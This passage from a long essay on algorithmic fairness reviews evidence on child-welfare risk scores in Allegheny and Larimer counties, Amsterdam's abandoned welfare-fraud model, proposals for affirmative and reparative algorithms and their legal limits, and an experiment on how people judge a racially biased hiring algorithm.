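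The political scientist Virginia Eubanks attacked the tool in her book *Automating Inequality* (2018), calling it "poverty profiling". Socialist Worker's *Let them eat data* sympathetically summarises her reasons. The tool used 131 variables, including whether a family had received welfare and whether the parent had been in foster care or in contact with the criminal justice system. Families who never need public help leave few such records. The people who phone the hotline also watch poor Black parents more closely, which skews the outcomes that the tool learns to predict. Those outcomes are new reports, which callers make, and placements, which an agency and a court decide, rather than maltreatment itself.

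The county stopped using welfare records in November 2018. It also stopped predicting new reports, because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). But the tool still predicts placement, which depends partly on how the agency treats families.

Eubanks and others also feared that a county short of money might one day let such a tool decide alone. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated what would have happened. They took the county's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 and compared them with an imaginary policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. The gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children was 20 percentage points under the imaginary policy and 9 points in reality. The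 county then pointed out errors in the data and supplied a better set, which Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, used to rerun the figures:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
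| Tool alone (imaginary) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

A cut-off of 15 gives one of the widest gaps for the tool, but in the original analysis the staff's decisions were less unequal than the tool's at every cut-off that Cheng and colleagues tried. So staff prevented a disparity that the tool alone would have created. The last row is very close to the first, so the tool had little net effect on the gap over these two years.

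To find out how staff did this, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. The staff described weighing the details of the allegation and making allowances for information unavailable to the tool. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) gives the example of a worker who read a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and thought a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant. The interviews took place in 2021, about three years after the last of the decisions in the data, so they suggest an explanation but don't prove it. Human discretion can also increase racial disparity, as it did in a bail study cited by Cheng and colleagues, where judges departed from an algorithm's recommendations.

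The corrected data also reversed the finding that the tool alone was more accurate than staff who used it. Cheng and colleagues had counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the county later removed the child or soon received another report, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. By this measure, the tool was at first more accurate, at 51.0% against 46.5%. With the corrected data it was less accurate, at 48.4% against 50.4%, and the researchers withdrew any claim about which was better. Inspection is possible here, as Kleinberg and colleagues said it would be, but even researchers with access to the county's records could not settle a basic comparison, partly because investigating a family changes the chance that its child enters foster care.

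Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that nobody designed the tool to work without people. They instead compared the county's decisions before and after it introduced the tool, using reports from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child, and 6 points more likely when the two children would have had the same score. The tool reduced both gaps by about 3 points, and it reduced the racial gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, where the tool sets a default.

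In a before-and-after comparison, the effect of some other change in the county can look like an effect of the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore checked their result on removals against the abuse reports that the county must always investigate, and found much the same effect. Their study covers a longer period than Cheng and colleagues' data, which may be why they find a larger improvement. Two of the three authors helped to develop the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues also report that wrongful and missed investigations both became rarer for Black and white children, but they identify these mistakes by whether a removal followed, so Eubanks's objection to using that outcome applies here too.

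The Allegheny studies of outcomes give moderate support to the tool as staff use it and none to using it alone. They do much less to answer the objections people raised in the county. The Department of Human Services describes seven discussion groups that researchers held with 35 parents, social workers, lawyers and managers of charities. The participants thought that such tools widened surveillance and repeated old biases, that the money would do more good if families received it, and that affected families should have more say. The department replies that these concerns did not appear justified, and that nobody had shown the participants the evidence of smaller racial gaps. That evidence is relevant to the complaint about bias, but not to who should have a say or whether the money would be better spent on families.

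The suggestion about money is worth testing, because Rittenhouse and colleagues themselves cite recent evidence that poverty is a cause of maltreatment as well as a correlate. If that is right, cash for poor families might prevent some of the cases the county now tries to predict, but a hotline would still need some way to sort its calls.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills ran an experiment with a similar tool in a large Colorado county, which the Allegheny department identifies as Larimer County. The tool used past records, but not race, to predict whether the agency would remove a child within two years. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. In a trial covering 4,681 children from November 2020 to March 2022, Grimon and Mills randomized whether a team could see the scores for a given household. The teams did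 not have to consult the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

The researchers judged the results by hospital records from across the state, which neither the social workers nor the tool's developers had seen. This avoids the circularity of judging an agency by its own decisions to remove children. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a fall from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. An index that combined six signs of possible maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, and the share of children with extremely high values on it fell from 1.5% to 0.6%.

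The teams investigated no more families than before, but they seem to have chosen better. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the score had been available and 6% when it had not. The teams did not simply pick the children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them focus more on what had changed. When Grimon and Mills simulated decisions by the algorithm alone, those decisions were worse than the teams' for both children's safety and equality. Comparing human with machine may therefore be the wrong comparison for this setting, because the two together did better than either alone.

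The main result is promising but not overwhelming. If the tool had no effect, chance would produce a change at least this large about 5% of the time for the index and about 7% of the time for injuries. The AEA RCT Registry shows that the researchers chose their hospital measures before they received the data, which reduces the risk that they picked measures that favoured the tool, but they did not specify the combined index in advance. The trial is also part of a research programme led by the tool's developers.

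The evidence on race is thin. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a low-risk Black child than another low-risk child, and with it they investigated both groups at similar rates. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The gaps in harm between disadvantaged children and others roughly halved with the score, though these changes could easily be due to chance.

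The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR, 2025), which campaigns against unnecessary removals, predicts that more use of such tools in Colorado will worsen a system in which Black children's share of the foster care population is nearly three times their share of the child population. The trial does not support this prediction, but it included too few Black children to rule it out.

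The trial also does not examine the tool's authority. Families whom the agency decides not to investigate often never learn that anyone reported them, so they cannot question a score. The full list of possible inputs is public, but the county and the developers agreed not to release the shorter list that the final model uses. Kleinberg and colleagues' case for algorithms depends on outsiders being able to examine choices such as which inputs to use.

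### Results from other counties

The benefits may not carry over to other places. In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a large county in the western United States where a technical fault let teams see the scores in the morning but not in the afternoon. They used about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023 to compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool was introduced. With the score, teams investigated somewhat fewer low-risk families and assigned more of the others to a less intrusive track. Decisions on high-risk cases did not change, and the effects faded with time.

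Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, examined over a million investigations in 121 counties. Where agencies adopted risk models, investigators confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children, but more often among poorer children and those at high risk. Agencies used these tools after deciding to investigate, so the result does not contradict those from Allegheny or Larimer, but it gives some support to Eubanks's charge. A county could narrow its racial gap and pass an audit for race while its agency intervened more in the lives of poor families. Whether that would be unjust depends on whether the extra confirmations were correct and on what the agency did next.

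How an agency uses a prediction is a separate policy choice. Allegheny County also has a programme called Hello Baby, and *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) describes using a risk model to decide which families should have priority for its preventive help. A wrong prediction here is more likely to waste a place in the programme than to lead to an investigation. The programme also makes it harder to separate a computational fix from the critics' third option, because the county changed what it offers families but still used an algorithm to allocate it.

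### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The city of Amsterdam compared Smart Check, its model for deciding which welfare applications deserved investigation, with real cases and abandoned the model. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms that government bodies use, Smart Check learned from past applications and used 15 pieces of information about each applicant to mark the application as worth investigating or not. An employee then checked the result.

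Amsterdam took unusual care over fairness. It consulted the people affected, left out sensitive characteristics and chose an "explainable boosting machine", a model that adds up a separate contribution from each factor, so an official can see what raised a score. Tests still showed bias against migrants and men, according to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, and the developers responded by reweighting the training data.

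In a common form of reweighting, developers give some past cases more weight than others so that group membership is no longer correlated with the outcome. Suppose the records hold 100 applications from migrants, 60 of them marked as worth investigating, and 100 from Dutch nationals, 40 of them marked. The developers count each marked migrant case as five-sixths of a case and each unmarked one as one and a quarter. They reverse these weights for Dutch nationals, so each group now has a weighted total of 50 marked and 50 unmarked cases. A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to use signs that an applicant is a migrant to predict that an application is suspicious.

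From April to July 2023 the city tried the revised model on real applications. The model was still biased, but now it wrongly singled out women and Dutch nationals. According to a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, the city found the system neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned the project. One likely reason for the failure is that reweighting balances the old records, and new applicants may differ from the people in those records. Some of the new gap may also have been chance, since the pilot lasted only a few months.

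The city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check because it might harm people whose lives were already precarious. A better model would have met only part of this objection. An applicant who is wrongly flagged is still investigated, even if the model makes mistakes about women and men at the same rate.

Amsterdam's case supports the claim that algorithms are open to inspection. According to Lighthouse Reports, when a reporter asked for the code and documents in 2023, the city handed over everything at once, and outsiders could run their own tests. But the city chose to be this open. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and that the French social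 security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Smart Check also had a better claim to legitimacy than COMPAS, since a public authority controlled it, published a description of it and stopped it when the results were poor. That doesn't settle how much weight the city should have given the council's opposition. The model's failure also doesn't show that the staff who screen applications without it are fair to women or to migrants. Their decisions need the same tests, which are harder to run on people, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out.

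Hilde Weerts, a researcher on algorithmic fairness in Eindhoven, suggests in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that governments might do better to prevent fraud than to detect it, and that they should address the causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top". But she finds it hard to say whether they should stop using algorithms for fraud detection altogether. In a welfare office, prevention could mean finding out which questions on the form applicants most often get wrong and rewriting them. Amsterdam's pilot compared a model with the city's existing way of working, so it did not test whether a simpler form would have worked better than either.

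## Algorithms designed to redress injustice

Amsterdam's developers reweighted their records so that Smart Check would treat migrants and Dutch nationals alike. Some writers think equal treatment is the wrong aim when groups start from unequal positions. They would build an affirmative algorithm, designed to prioritise historically marginalised groups. They share much of the structural critique, but conclude that an unjust setting calls for changing the computation, not necessarily for reducing it.

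A designer might raise a group's scores to correct them, because biased or incomplete records have made them too low. A designer might also favour a group as redress, even if its scores are accurate, because society owes it help given how it came to be disadvantaged. Correction and redress need different evidence, and courts treat them differently.

### A cut-off of 70 for one group and 65 for another

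Suppose an employer scores applicants out of 100 and interviews those from group A who score at least 70 and those from group B who score at least 65. The gap is justified as a correction if a B applicant with 65 would do the job as well as an A applicant with 70, and if the same holds at nearby scores.

To show this, the employer needs to compare scores with an outcome that the same bias has not affected. As with base rates, a difference between the groups' average scores is not enough. The employer could hire people from both groups across a range of scores and then compare their sales or error counts, rather than ratings by managers, who may share the old recruiters' prejudices. If B employees perform like A employees who scored five points higher, the gap is about right. Kleinberg and colleagues' test, which changes one detail in an application, is cheaper but misses any bias that does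 not depend on that detail.

The estimate could easily be wrong. The table shows what the two cut-offs do if the score really understates B applicants by five, two or eight points.

| True bias against B | Lowest corrected score interviewed (A, B) | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 70, 70 | Nobody |
| 2 points | 70, 67 | A applicants at 67 to 69, while equally good B applicants get interviews |
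| 8 points | 70, 73 | B applicants at 70 to 72, while equally good A applicants get interviews |

If the employer has overestimated the bias, the weakest B hires will tend to do worse than the weakest A hires, which could strengthen the prejudice the policy was meant to counter. The employer can check for this and shrink the gap. If it keeps the three extra points instead, it would have to defend them as redress.

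Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, want the size of such adjustments to be based on evidence. They point out that technologists often have little guidance when choosing how much to correct. One of their examples is the University of Michigan, which used to give applicants from underrepresented minorities 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. If the university had found that its preference for the children of alumni put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, the bonus would have had an empirical basis.

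Knowing where a bias comes from can also show that a lower cut-off is the wrong remedy. Ho and Xiang imagine a technology company that scores applicants partly on how many optional computer science courses they took. Minority students took fewer because they felt alienated in those classes, and for them the number of courses barely predicts later performance. A lower cut-off would help weak and strong minority applicants alike. Giving the course count less weight for minority applicants would better identify the strong ones, but the algorithm would need data on who belongs to a minority.

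### Correcting poor medical records

Race adjustments can serve a similar purpose in medicine when one group's records are poorer, as Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson argued in 2024. Suppose that in each of two groups, 20% of patients have a close relative who had a certain cancer. Doctors have recorded 90% of these family histories in the first group but only 50% in the second. Among patients with no recorded history, about 2% of the first group and 11% of the second do have such a relative. An algorithm that ignores group membership treats these patients alike, so it underestimates the risk for those in the second group. One that considers group membership can raise its estimates for them, and more of them will be offered screening.

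Medical societies have recently been removing race and ethnicity from clinical equations. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026) counts at least 42 clinical calculators that use race or ethnicity, and reports removals from equations including those for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk. The paper notes that either removing or adding race can reduce bias, depending on the use. An adjustment that makes up for missing data is very different from one that treats a group's poorer health as normal.

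Race may also be a proxy for something doctors could measure directly. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) sets out a method for finding such factors and tests it on lung function using British and US health data. The method builds models from individual characteristics, without race or another demographic variable, and compares their results with those of the adjusted equation. If the models predict as well, the demographic variable is unnecessary.

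### Lower risk scores for Black defendants

Correcting biased risk scores means adjusting them only until they are accurate. Marilyn Zhang (2022), in a paper also called *Affirmative Algorithms*, argues that fairness requires courts to go further and lower the scores of Black defendants even if the arrest data contain no bias.

She starts from Elizabeth Anderson's idea of relational equality, which holds that people can relate as equals only if everyone has certain basic capabilities: to live safely, to take part in the economy and to act as a citizen. Pretrial detention damages all three. Detainees risk assault and illness, their work suffers, and many cannot vote in practice, although they keep the right. They also plead guilty almost three times as fast as defendants who are free. Where many residents are already in jail, each further detention weakens the families and local networks through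 which other people find work. So a false positive rate of 20% for both races would still do more harm to Black communities.

On this view, even a court that could predict reoffending perfectly should release some Black defendants who would go on to commit minor crimes. Marilyn Zhang accepts that predictions for Black defendants would become less accurate. On public safety, she cites evidence that detention is associated with more offending later, and that only 1% of defendants released before trial in Washington, D.C., were rearrested for violent crimes. But she says the extra crime must not damage the capabilities the policy is supposed to protect, which is a risk because the victims may well live in the same neighbourhoods as the defendants. She leaves the size of the adjustment to local democratic decisions.

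Much of the harm she describes depends on where a defendant lives. Yet a Black defendant from a suburb where few people are jailed would get a reduction, while a white defendant from a neighbourhood where many are jailed would not. She allows that the argument may extend to other heavily jailed communities, and she counts as a harm the stigma that links Black people with crime wherever they live. But if the damage to neighbourhoods is the main concern, an algorithm could consider the neighbourhood itself.

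### Measuring places as well as groups

*Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should measure such conditions directly. Kasirzadeh, who wrote about Mandy's loan, is a co-author. The paper defines a social determinant as a feature of a place, institution or policy that social forces have shaped and that everyone in that setting shares. An average over an area's residents counts only if nobody drew the area's boundary according to the characteristic being averaged. School funding per pupil in a postcode area qualifies. An applicant's race does not, because it belongs to the individual. Nor does the postcode, which is only a label and, unlike school funding, is not something a government can improve.

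Group labels can hide large differences in these conditions. In Californian census data for 2023, African American women had a median income of $38,000 in the least deprived areas and $18,800 in the most deprived. Part of this gap is expected because the index used ranks areas by socio-economic disadvantage, but an algorithm that gave all these women the same boost would ignore this gap. Similarly, in one US healthcare system, white women in deprived areas had their first breast screening more than three years later, on average, than those in affluent areas, although the same guideline applied to both.

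Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 screenings in a deprived region. When women there were first screened at the ages typical of the affluent region, early detections rose from 1,367 to 1,461. This is an estimate of the possible benefit of earlier screening. The researchers did not test any way of getting women screened earlier, and they do not claim that the simulation identifies what delays screening.

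They also warn that help based only on group membership can create a new injustice. Suppose a college with 50 places reserves 25 for minority applicants, who make up 60 of its 200 applicants. The other 140 compete for the remaining 25 places. Some of them come from poor districts and went to the same underfunded schools as many minority applicants, but they face tougher competition than minority applicants from rich districts. Tang and colleagues prove in a simplified model that a quota can have this effect. The harm becomes more likely as the quota grows and, more surprisingly, as the gap in preparation between rich and poor regions narrows.

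The model assumes that within a region, preparation does not depend on race, so it leaves out discrimination within schools, one of the better reasons to consider race as well as place. Tang and colleagues mainly propose to audit algorithms by comparing their predictions across levels of area deprivation, much as demographic parity compares groups. An employer could use such an audit to find out whether it rejects applicants from deprived districts more often, but it would still have to decide how to respond.

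### Estimating the cost of housing reparations

An algorithm can also help to plan a remedy without deciding anyone's case. *Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022) begins by looking for the effects of past housing policy. In the late 1930s, a US federal agency graded neighbourhoods from A to D by lending risk, and neighbourhoods with many Black or immigrant residents typically got a D. In the 1940s, ten-year returns on homes in D neighbourhoods were 16 to 20 percentage points lower than in other neighbourhoods nearby, and home values there were still lower in 2016. Differences missing from the old records may explain some of this gap, and the paper treats the grades partly as a sign of prejudice that already existed.

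They then devised a method to estimate how much money a rejected Black applicant would need before a lender's algorithm approved a loan at a good interest rate. The city of Evanston, Illinois, gives eligible Black residents $25,000 towards housing, and the method could show whether that is enough. If a lender requires a 10% deposit on a $300,000 home, an applicant with $5,000 saved needs exactly $25,000 more. Another applicant might have the deposit but too much debt for her income, so the city might help her more by paying off some of the debt.

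So and D'Ignazio (2024), in *Race-neutral vs race-conscious*, used a predictive model to compare lending programmes. They estimate that race-conscious programmes aimed at individuals, if available nationally, would be two to three times as effective at closing the racial gap in housing wealth as other existing special credit programmes. Although this is a forecast rather than a trial result, it helps with the kind of comparison between remedies that Kasirzadeh asked for.

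### Algorithmic reparation

Davis, Williams and Yang (2021) propose the most ambitious form of redress in *Algorithmic Reparation*. They argue that research on fair machine learning wrongly assumes that society already rewards merit, and so tries to make algorithms indifferent to identity. They would instead use algorithms to direct resources to people society has systematically deprived of them. Legal reparation usually requires an identifiable wrongdoer and victim. Davis and colleagues drop this requirement, which structural injustice seldom meets.

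A conference version of *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) applies the idea to a recruitment tool that Amazon began developing in 2014. Amazon trained it on ten years of records from a mostly male industry. Although the company had removed gender from the data, the tool marked down CVs that mentioned women's colleges or organisations, and Amazon eventually dropped it. A reparative tool would use gender openly, raising the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants and perhaps lowering scores for stereotypically masculine traits. It would also account for how gender combines with race, age and disability. Davis and colleagues expect the resulting hires to make such careers seem more normal for others. They write that a company that cannot achieve these aims should not use machine learning for hiring.

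They don't say how large the boost should be, or how a company would know it had failed. Ho and Xiang's method gives a size for the boost, but only for harm the institution itself helped cause. *The Injustice of Fairness*, a 2026 book by Davis and Williams, again argues for replacing fairness with repair and redress. People disagree about what repair means, as Aurora Zhang points out in *Redress and worldmaking*, a 2023 paper on housing.

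### Three objections

An applicant from group A who scores 68 may complain that he lost an interview to someone from group B who scored 66. If the five-point gap corrects a real bias, a B applicant with 66 is as strong as an A applicant with 71, and a single cut-off would have rejected the better candidate. That reasoning holds on average, but some B applicants suffered no bias and get the five points anyway. If the gap is instead meant to redress injustice, the employer has to argue, as Marilyn Zhang does, that fairness sometimes permits unequal treatment of similar people. This argument is easier to accept when the applicant from A has had a comfortable start than when he went to the same poor school as his rival.

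It is also unclear who should decide which groups count. Davis and colleagues want attention to combinations of identities, but these groups soon become small. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 30 combinations, so 1,000 applicants would average 33 per combination, too few to measure a five-point bias reliably. Someone has to merge groups, and the choice may affect who benefits. Davis and colleagues would involve affected communities in the design. Evanston instead based eligibility on local history. Its programme is for Black people who lived in the city between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors did. Tying the group to a particular wrong makes the choice easier to defend, but leaves out people harmed elsewhere.

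Critics can also repeat the objection that adjusting a score only treats symptoms. One reply, in the University of Bristol's *Algorithmic reparation*, is that algorithms offer a starting point when larger claims for reparation are too ambitious to succeed. This is plausible but is a claim about politics that needs evidence. A stronger reply is that jobs and homes are causes as well as effects, since a family with a home can pass on wealth. However, So and colleagues cite research suggesting that one-off payments might not close the racial wealth gap, because wealth would keep growing at different rates. Zhang and Hosoi therefore want to change the rules of lending as well as who gets a loan.

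### Legal limits in the United States and the EU

If A and B were racial groups, the two cut-offs would probably be illegal in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans adjusting job aptitude tests by race, as Ho and Xiang note, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from deciding by race. Public bodies must also respect the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In 2003 the Supreme Court struck down the University of Michigan's 20-point bonus but let its law school consider race flexibly when judging each applicant. In June 2023 the Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. According to Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues in *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), that ruling may affect affirmative action more widely.

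Even before that ruling, Ho and Xiang thought the admissions cases were a poor basis for algorithms, because the Court objected to giving race a fixed weight, which an algorithm can hardly avoid. They preferred the cases on government contracts, which allowed a public body to favour minority-owned firms if it had strong evidence of discrimination it had played a part in, and if the remedy closely fitted the harm. The 2023 majority still accepted remedies for specific, identified cases of unlawful discrimination, so this approach is not entirely ruled out. But it is little use against structural injustice, because the harm can rarely be traced to one institution.

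Designers probably have more freedom before an algorithm is in use. In 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that the city of New Haven could not discard the results of a firefighters' promotion test, but it did not object to the designers' earlier efforts to remove bias from the test. Weerts and colleagues read Kim's *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) as saying that using race to remove bias often does not count as affirmative action.

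Pressure on firms to look for bias may be weakening. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy can be unlawful because it harms one group disproportionately, even if nobody intended the harm. In 2026 the US housing department proposed to rescind its disparate-impact rule, according to *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026). Rescinding the rule would not by itself abolish disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court has upheld them under the Fair Housing Act itself.

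EU law allows but generally does not require member states to adopt "positive action" for disadvantaged groups. The EU's Court of Justice has set strict limits in cases about jobs for women. Weerts and colleagues conclude that a preference may only break ties between similarly qualified candidates, must leave room for an individual's circumstances to change the result, and must be proportionate. An employer might treat scores within a narrow band as equal and then prefer the underrepresented group, as long as someone reviews each case. If the scores measure qualifications well, automatically choosing a woman who scored 65 over a man who scored 69 would probably be unlawful.

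Weerts and colleagues argue that if the scores are biased against women, correcting them is a way to avoid discrimination and should not face these limits. They cite the dating app Breeze, which asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust its algorithm so that users with dark skin or non-Dutch origins were recommended as often as others. The institute replied that Breeze had to act. But a model that simply adds points for sex would probably be unlawful, even if it made the scores more accurate, unless sex has a causal connection with the outcome. It is safer to train the model on a better outcome variable. The EU's AI Act, adopted after Weerts and colleagues wrote, gives firms another reason to look for bias, because it sets data and risk management duties for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring.

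The law in both places therefore allows correction more readily than redress. This favours the proposals that depart least from ordinary fairness work, because their aim is still an accurate score.

### Neutral fixes and computational fixes

These proposals reject neutral fixes more than computational ones. Marilyn Zhang takes no position on whether courts should use risk scores, and accepts that abolishing pretrial detention may be the fairest option. Davis and colleagues would remove some systems. But both would decide whether to use an algorithm by looking at what it does in a particular setting. So and colleagues use computation to estimate what a remedy would cost.

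Someone who learns about discrimination in hiring could therefore reasonably want recruitment software to give extra weight to the applicants whom past recruiters passed over. Davis and colleagues expect the public to resist such preferences. Lima and colleagues set out to test this prediction, among other things.

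## First experiment: describing racial injustice before a biased hiring algorithm

In the earlier of their two 2025 papers, Lima and colleagues described a hiring algorithm that gives Black applicants lower scores, and tested whether people judged it more harshly after reading about racial injustice in hiring. On average, the reading made almost no difference, but white participants became somewhat more critical of the algorithm and the other participants somewhat less.

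### The scenario and the questions

The researchers recruited 725 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 716 who passed the attention checks. About half, chosen at random, first read two paragraphs about racial injustice. These participants were told that racial discrimination has been part of American society from the start, that companies have a history of "refusing to hire Black job applicants while prioritizing their White counterparts", and that Black people still find it harder to get hired despite some efforts at reform.

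All 716 participants then read about a company that scores job applications with an algorithm and uses the scores to decide whom to interview. An investigation later finds that Black applicants get lower scores than white applicants with similar qualifications.

The researchers also varied what they told participants about how the algorithm worked. A third of participants read no explanation. Another third read that the algorithm had learned to score applicants from the company's past decisions. The rest read this explanation and a warning that the algorithm would repeat any bias in those decisions. Two versions of the opening and three of the scenario made six groups (a 2×3 design). Lima and colleagues added the explanation and the warning because a history of biased hiring gives people little reason to distrust an algorithm unless they know it learns from that history.

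Participants rated their agreement with pairs of statements on a scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). Three pairs concerned distributive fairness (whether the scores are fair), procedural fairness (whether the method of calculating them is fair), and interpersonal fairness (whether the algorithm treats applicants with respect and dignity). A fourth pair measured trust in the scores. Other questions covered what should happen to the algorithm, who was to blame, and the participants' politics, race and beliefs about injustice.

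The opening paragraphs present only part of the structural critique. They describe employers who treated Black and white applicants differently, which is closer to the case of a prejudiced recruiter than to Mandy's rising rents. Nobody proposes the algorithm in the scenario as a remedy for discrimination, so it is not a computational fix, and a lower rating would show only that a participant had become more critical of one biased algorithm.

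### The average effect

Lima and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the two paragraphs on any of the four ratings. The P value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed, and by convention a difference is significant if its P value is below 5%. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns against misreading the P value as the probability that there is no effect. A non-significant result may mean that the effect is tiny, or that the experiment was too small to detect it.

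A confidence interval helps to tell these apart by giving the range of effects "compatible" with the data, as *Common misinterpretations of statistical significance and P-values in dairy research* puts it. *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* simulates two experiments, each comparing two treatments with results around 1,000 and each giving a P value of about 0.6. With 50 measurements per treatment, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −30 to 50, so any real difference is small. With three measurements per treatment, it runs from −177 to 277, so we learn almost nothing about the difference.

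For distributive fairness, Lima and colleagues report an effect of −0.010, and their standard error gives a 95% interval from −0.40 to 0.38, which includes a noticeable fall. The estimate covers only the participants who read neither the note nor the warning, about a third of the sample, because the researchers coded the baseline version of each text as 0 and the other versions as 1. The blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that the "main effect" in such a model is the effect in the baseline group, which may differ from the average effect.

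If the six groups were about equal in size, then averaged over all three versions of the scenario, the paragraphs on injustice changed ratings of distributive fairness by 0.04, procedural fairness by less than 0.01, interpersonal fairness by 0.02 and trust by −0.05. Each interval extends about 0.2 points to either side. The largest fall included in any interval is 0.27, for trust, on a scale six points long. This is fairly good evidence that the paragraphs did not make the sample as a whole much more critical of the algorithm.

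### Opposite reactions by race

An average change near zero can result from opposite changes that cancel out. Lima and colleagues had planned to look for differences by race, and recruited white people and people of other races through two parallel studies so that each group would make up about half the sample. They classed the 372 white participants as "advantaged" and the other 344 as "disadvantaged". They expected white participants either to keep their views or to become more favourable to the algorithm, because people often resist information that portrays their own group as privileged.

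Their statistical model for each rating has the form

$$\text{rating} = a + b_1F + b_2W + b_3FW$$

where $F$ is 1 for participants who read about injustice and 0 for the others, and $W$ is 1 for white participants and 0 for the disadvantaged group. Reading about injustice changes the disadvantaged group's average rating by $b_1$ and white participants' average by $b_1+b_3$. The term $b_3$ is the interaction effect, the difference between the two groups' reactions. For distributive fairness, $b_1$ is 0.388 and $b_3$ is −0.657, so white participants' ratings changed by −0.269. The table gives the results for all four ratings, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

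| | Disadvantaged group, without and with the paragraphs | Change (95% interval) | White participants, without and with the paragraphs | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributive fairness | −1.56, −1.17 | 0.388 (0.07 to 0.71) | −1.32, −1.59 | −0.269 (−0.57 to 0.03) |
| Procedural fairness | −1.46, −1.08 | 0.378 (0.05 to 0.70) | −1.11, −1.47 | −0.352 (−0.66 to −0.04) |
| Interpersonal fairness | −1.35, −1.04 | 0.305 (0.01 to 0.60) | −1.34, −1.57 | −0.234 (−0.51 to 0.04) |
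| Trust | −1.48, −1.29 | 0.193 (−0.13 to 0.51) | −1.27, −1.55 | −0.281 (−0.59 to 0.02) |

The interaction is statistically significant for all four ratings, but not all the changes within each group are. The disadvantaged group's ratings rose significantly for the three kinds of fairness, while white participants' ratings fell significantly only for procedural fairness.

The paragraphs may have raised the disadvantaged group's trust as much as its view of fairness, since the intervals for the two effects overlap widely. Only the effect on fairness was significant, but the research methods blog Data Colada warns against inferring a difference from one significant and one non-significant result.

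Neither group came to approve of the algorithm. The disadvantaged group's average for distributive fairness rose from −1.56 to −1.17, so they still thought the scores were unfair.

Lima and colleagues conclude that the two groups largely agreed until they read about injustice, and then diverged. This fits the results for interpersonal fairness, where the gap between the groups grew from 0.01 to 0.53. It is less accurate for procedural fairness, where the gap changed direction but hardly grew. White participants' ratings were 0.35 higher than the other group's without the paragraphs and 0.38 lower with them.

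The near-zero average also depends on who took part. If three-quarters of participants had been white, and each group had reacted as it did in the experiment, average ratings would have fallen by 0.10 to 0.17. The predictive claim would then have been right about the direction of the change, though the change would still have been small.

### Learning that the algorithm repeats past bias

The note and the warning are closer to the critics' argument than the history of hiring is, because they explain how an algorithm perpetuates an old injustice. Participants did learn from them. Agreement that algorithms reproduce human bias was already 1.25 on the scale from −3 to 3. It was 0.60 higher among people who read the note alone and 0.76 higher among those who also read the warning.

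Lima and colleagues nevertheless report that explaining how an algorithm works has little or no effect on how fair people think it is or how much they trust it. They suggest that rules requiring ordinary users to spot unfair algorithms may therefore fail.

That null result is less secure than the one for the paragraphs on injustice. Averaged over people who had and had not read about injustice, the warning changed trust by about −0.26 (about −0.53 to 0.01). Most of the fall came from white participants, whose trust dropped by 0.605 (−0.99 to −0.22), about twice as much as after the paragraphs on injustice, and whose rating of distributive fairness fell by 0.402. Neither rating changed significantly in the disadvantaged group.

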